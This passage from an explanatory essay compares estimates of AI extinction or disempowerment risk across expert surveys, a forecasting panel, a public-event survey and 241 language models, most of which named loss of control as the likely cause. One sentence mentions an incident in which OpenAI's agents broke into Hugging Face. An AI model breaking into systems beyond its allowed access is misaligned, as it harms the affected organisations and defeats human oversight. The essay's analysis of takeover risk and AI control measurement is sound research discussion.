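The estimates differ partly because the surveys asked about different events. An AI that took permanent control without killing many people would count as disempowerment in the researchers' survey but not as a catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed disease might count in the Institute's survey, even though no AI had taken control. The researchers' question is closer to takeover but still broader. By the same rule that applies to Linda, a reader who gives 5% to extinction or disempowerment from AI can't consistently give 10% to one particular way it could happen.

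The assumed pace of AI progress matters just as much. The experts' median is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute found that optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected earlier disasters to force governments to act. For a reader persuaded by METR's evidence of faster research, the 10% deserves more weight than the 2%.

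Estimates also depend on who answers. People who come to a public event about AI's dangers are not a random sample, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives this as one likely reason for its high figures. Its survey also took place more than two years after the researchers' survey, added a bracketed qualification with the word "unimpeded", and offered ranges instead of a blank space. Group loyalty may also play a part. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes an online debate that has begun to turn tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". Skill at forecasting doesn't remove the disagreement. Kauk cites a tournament in which the estimates of proven forecasters and specialists differed by roughly a factor of ten.

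The language models agree with one another far more than people do. The middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, and 88% of their answers named loss of control as the most likely cause. But the 241 models' answers are not independent, because the models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by later training. Pricier models gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. That could be a sign of better judgement, but price is only a rough guide to ability, and nobody can yet check which answer is right.

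The human surveys are also older than the most relevant evidence. The researchers answered in 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel finished a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Asking them again would show whether the incident changed their minds, but a new median wouldn't show which step they had reconsidered. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends a more direct approach, trying to measure how likely each of the most promising methods of controlling an AI is to work. These measurements would replace some of the guesses about the steps that depend on oversight.
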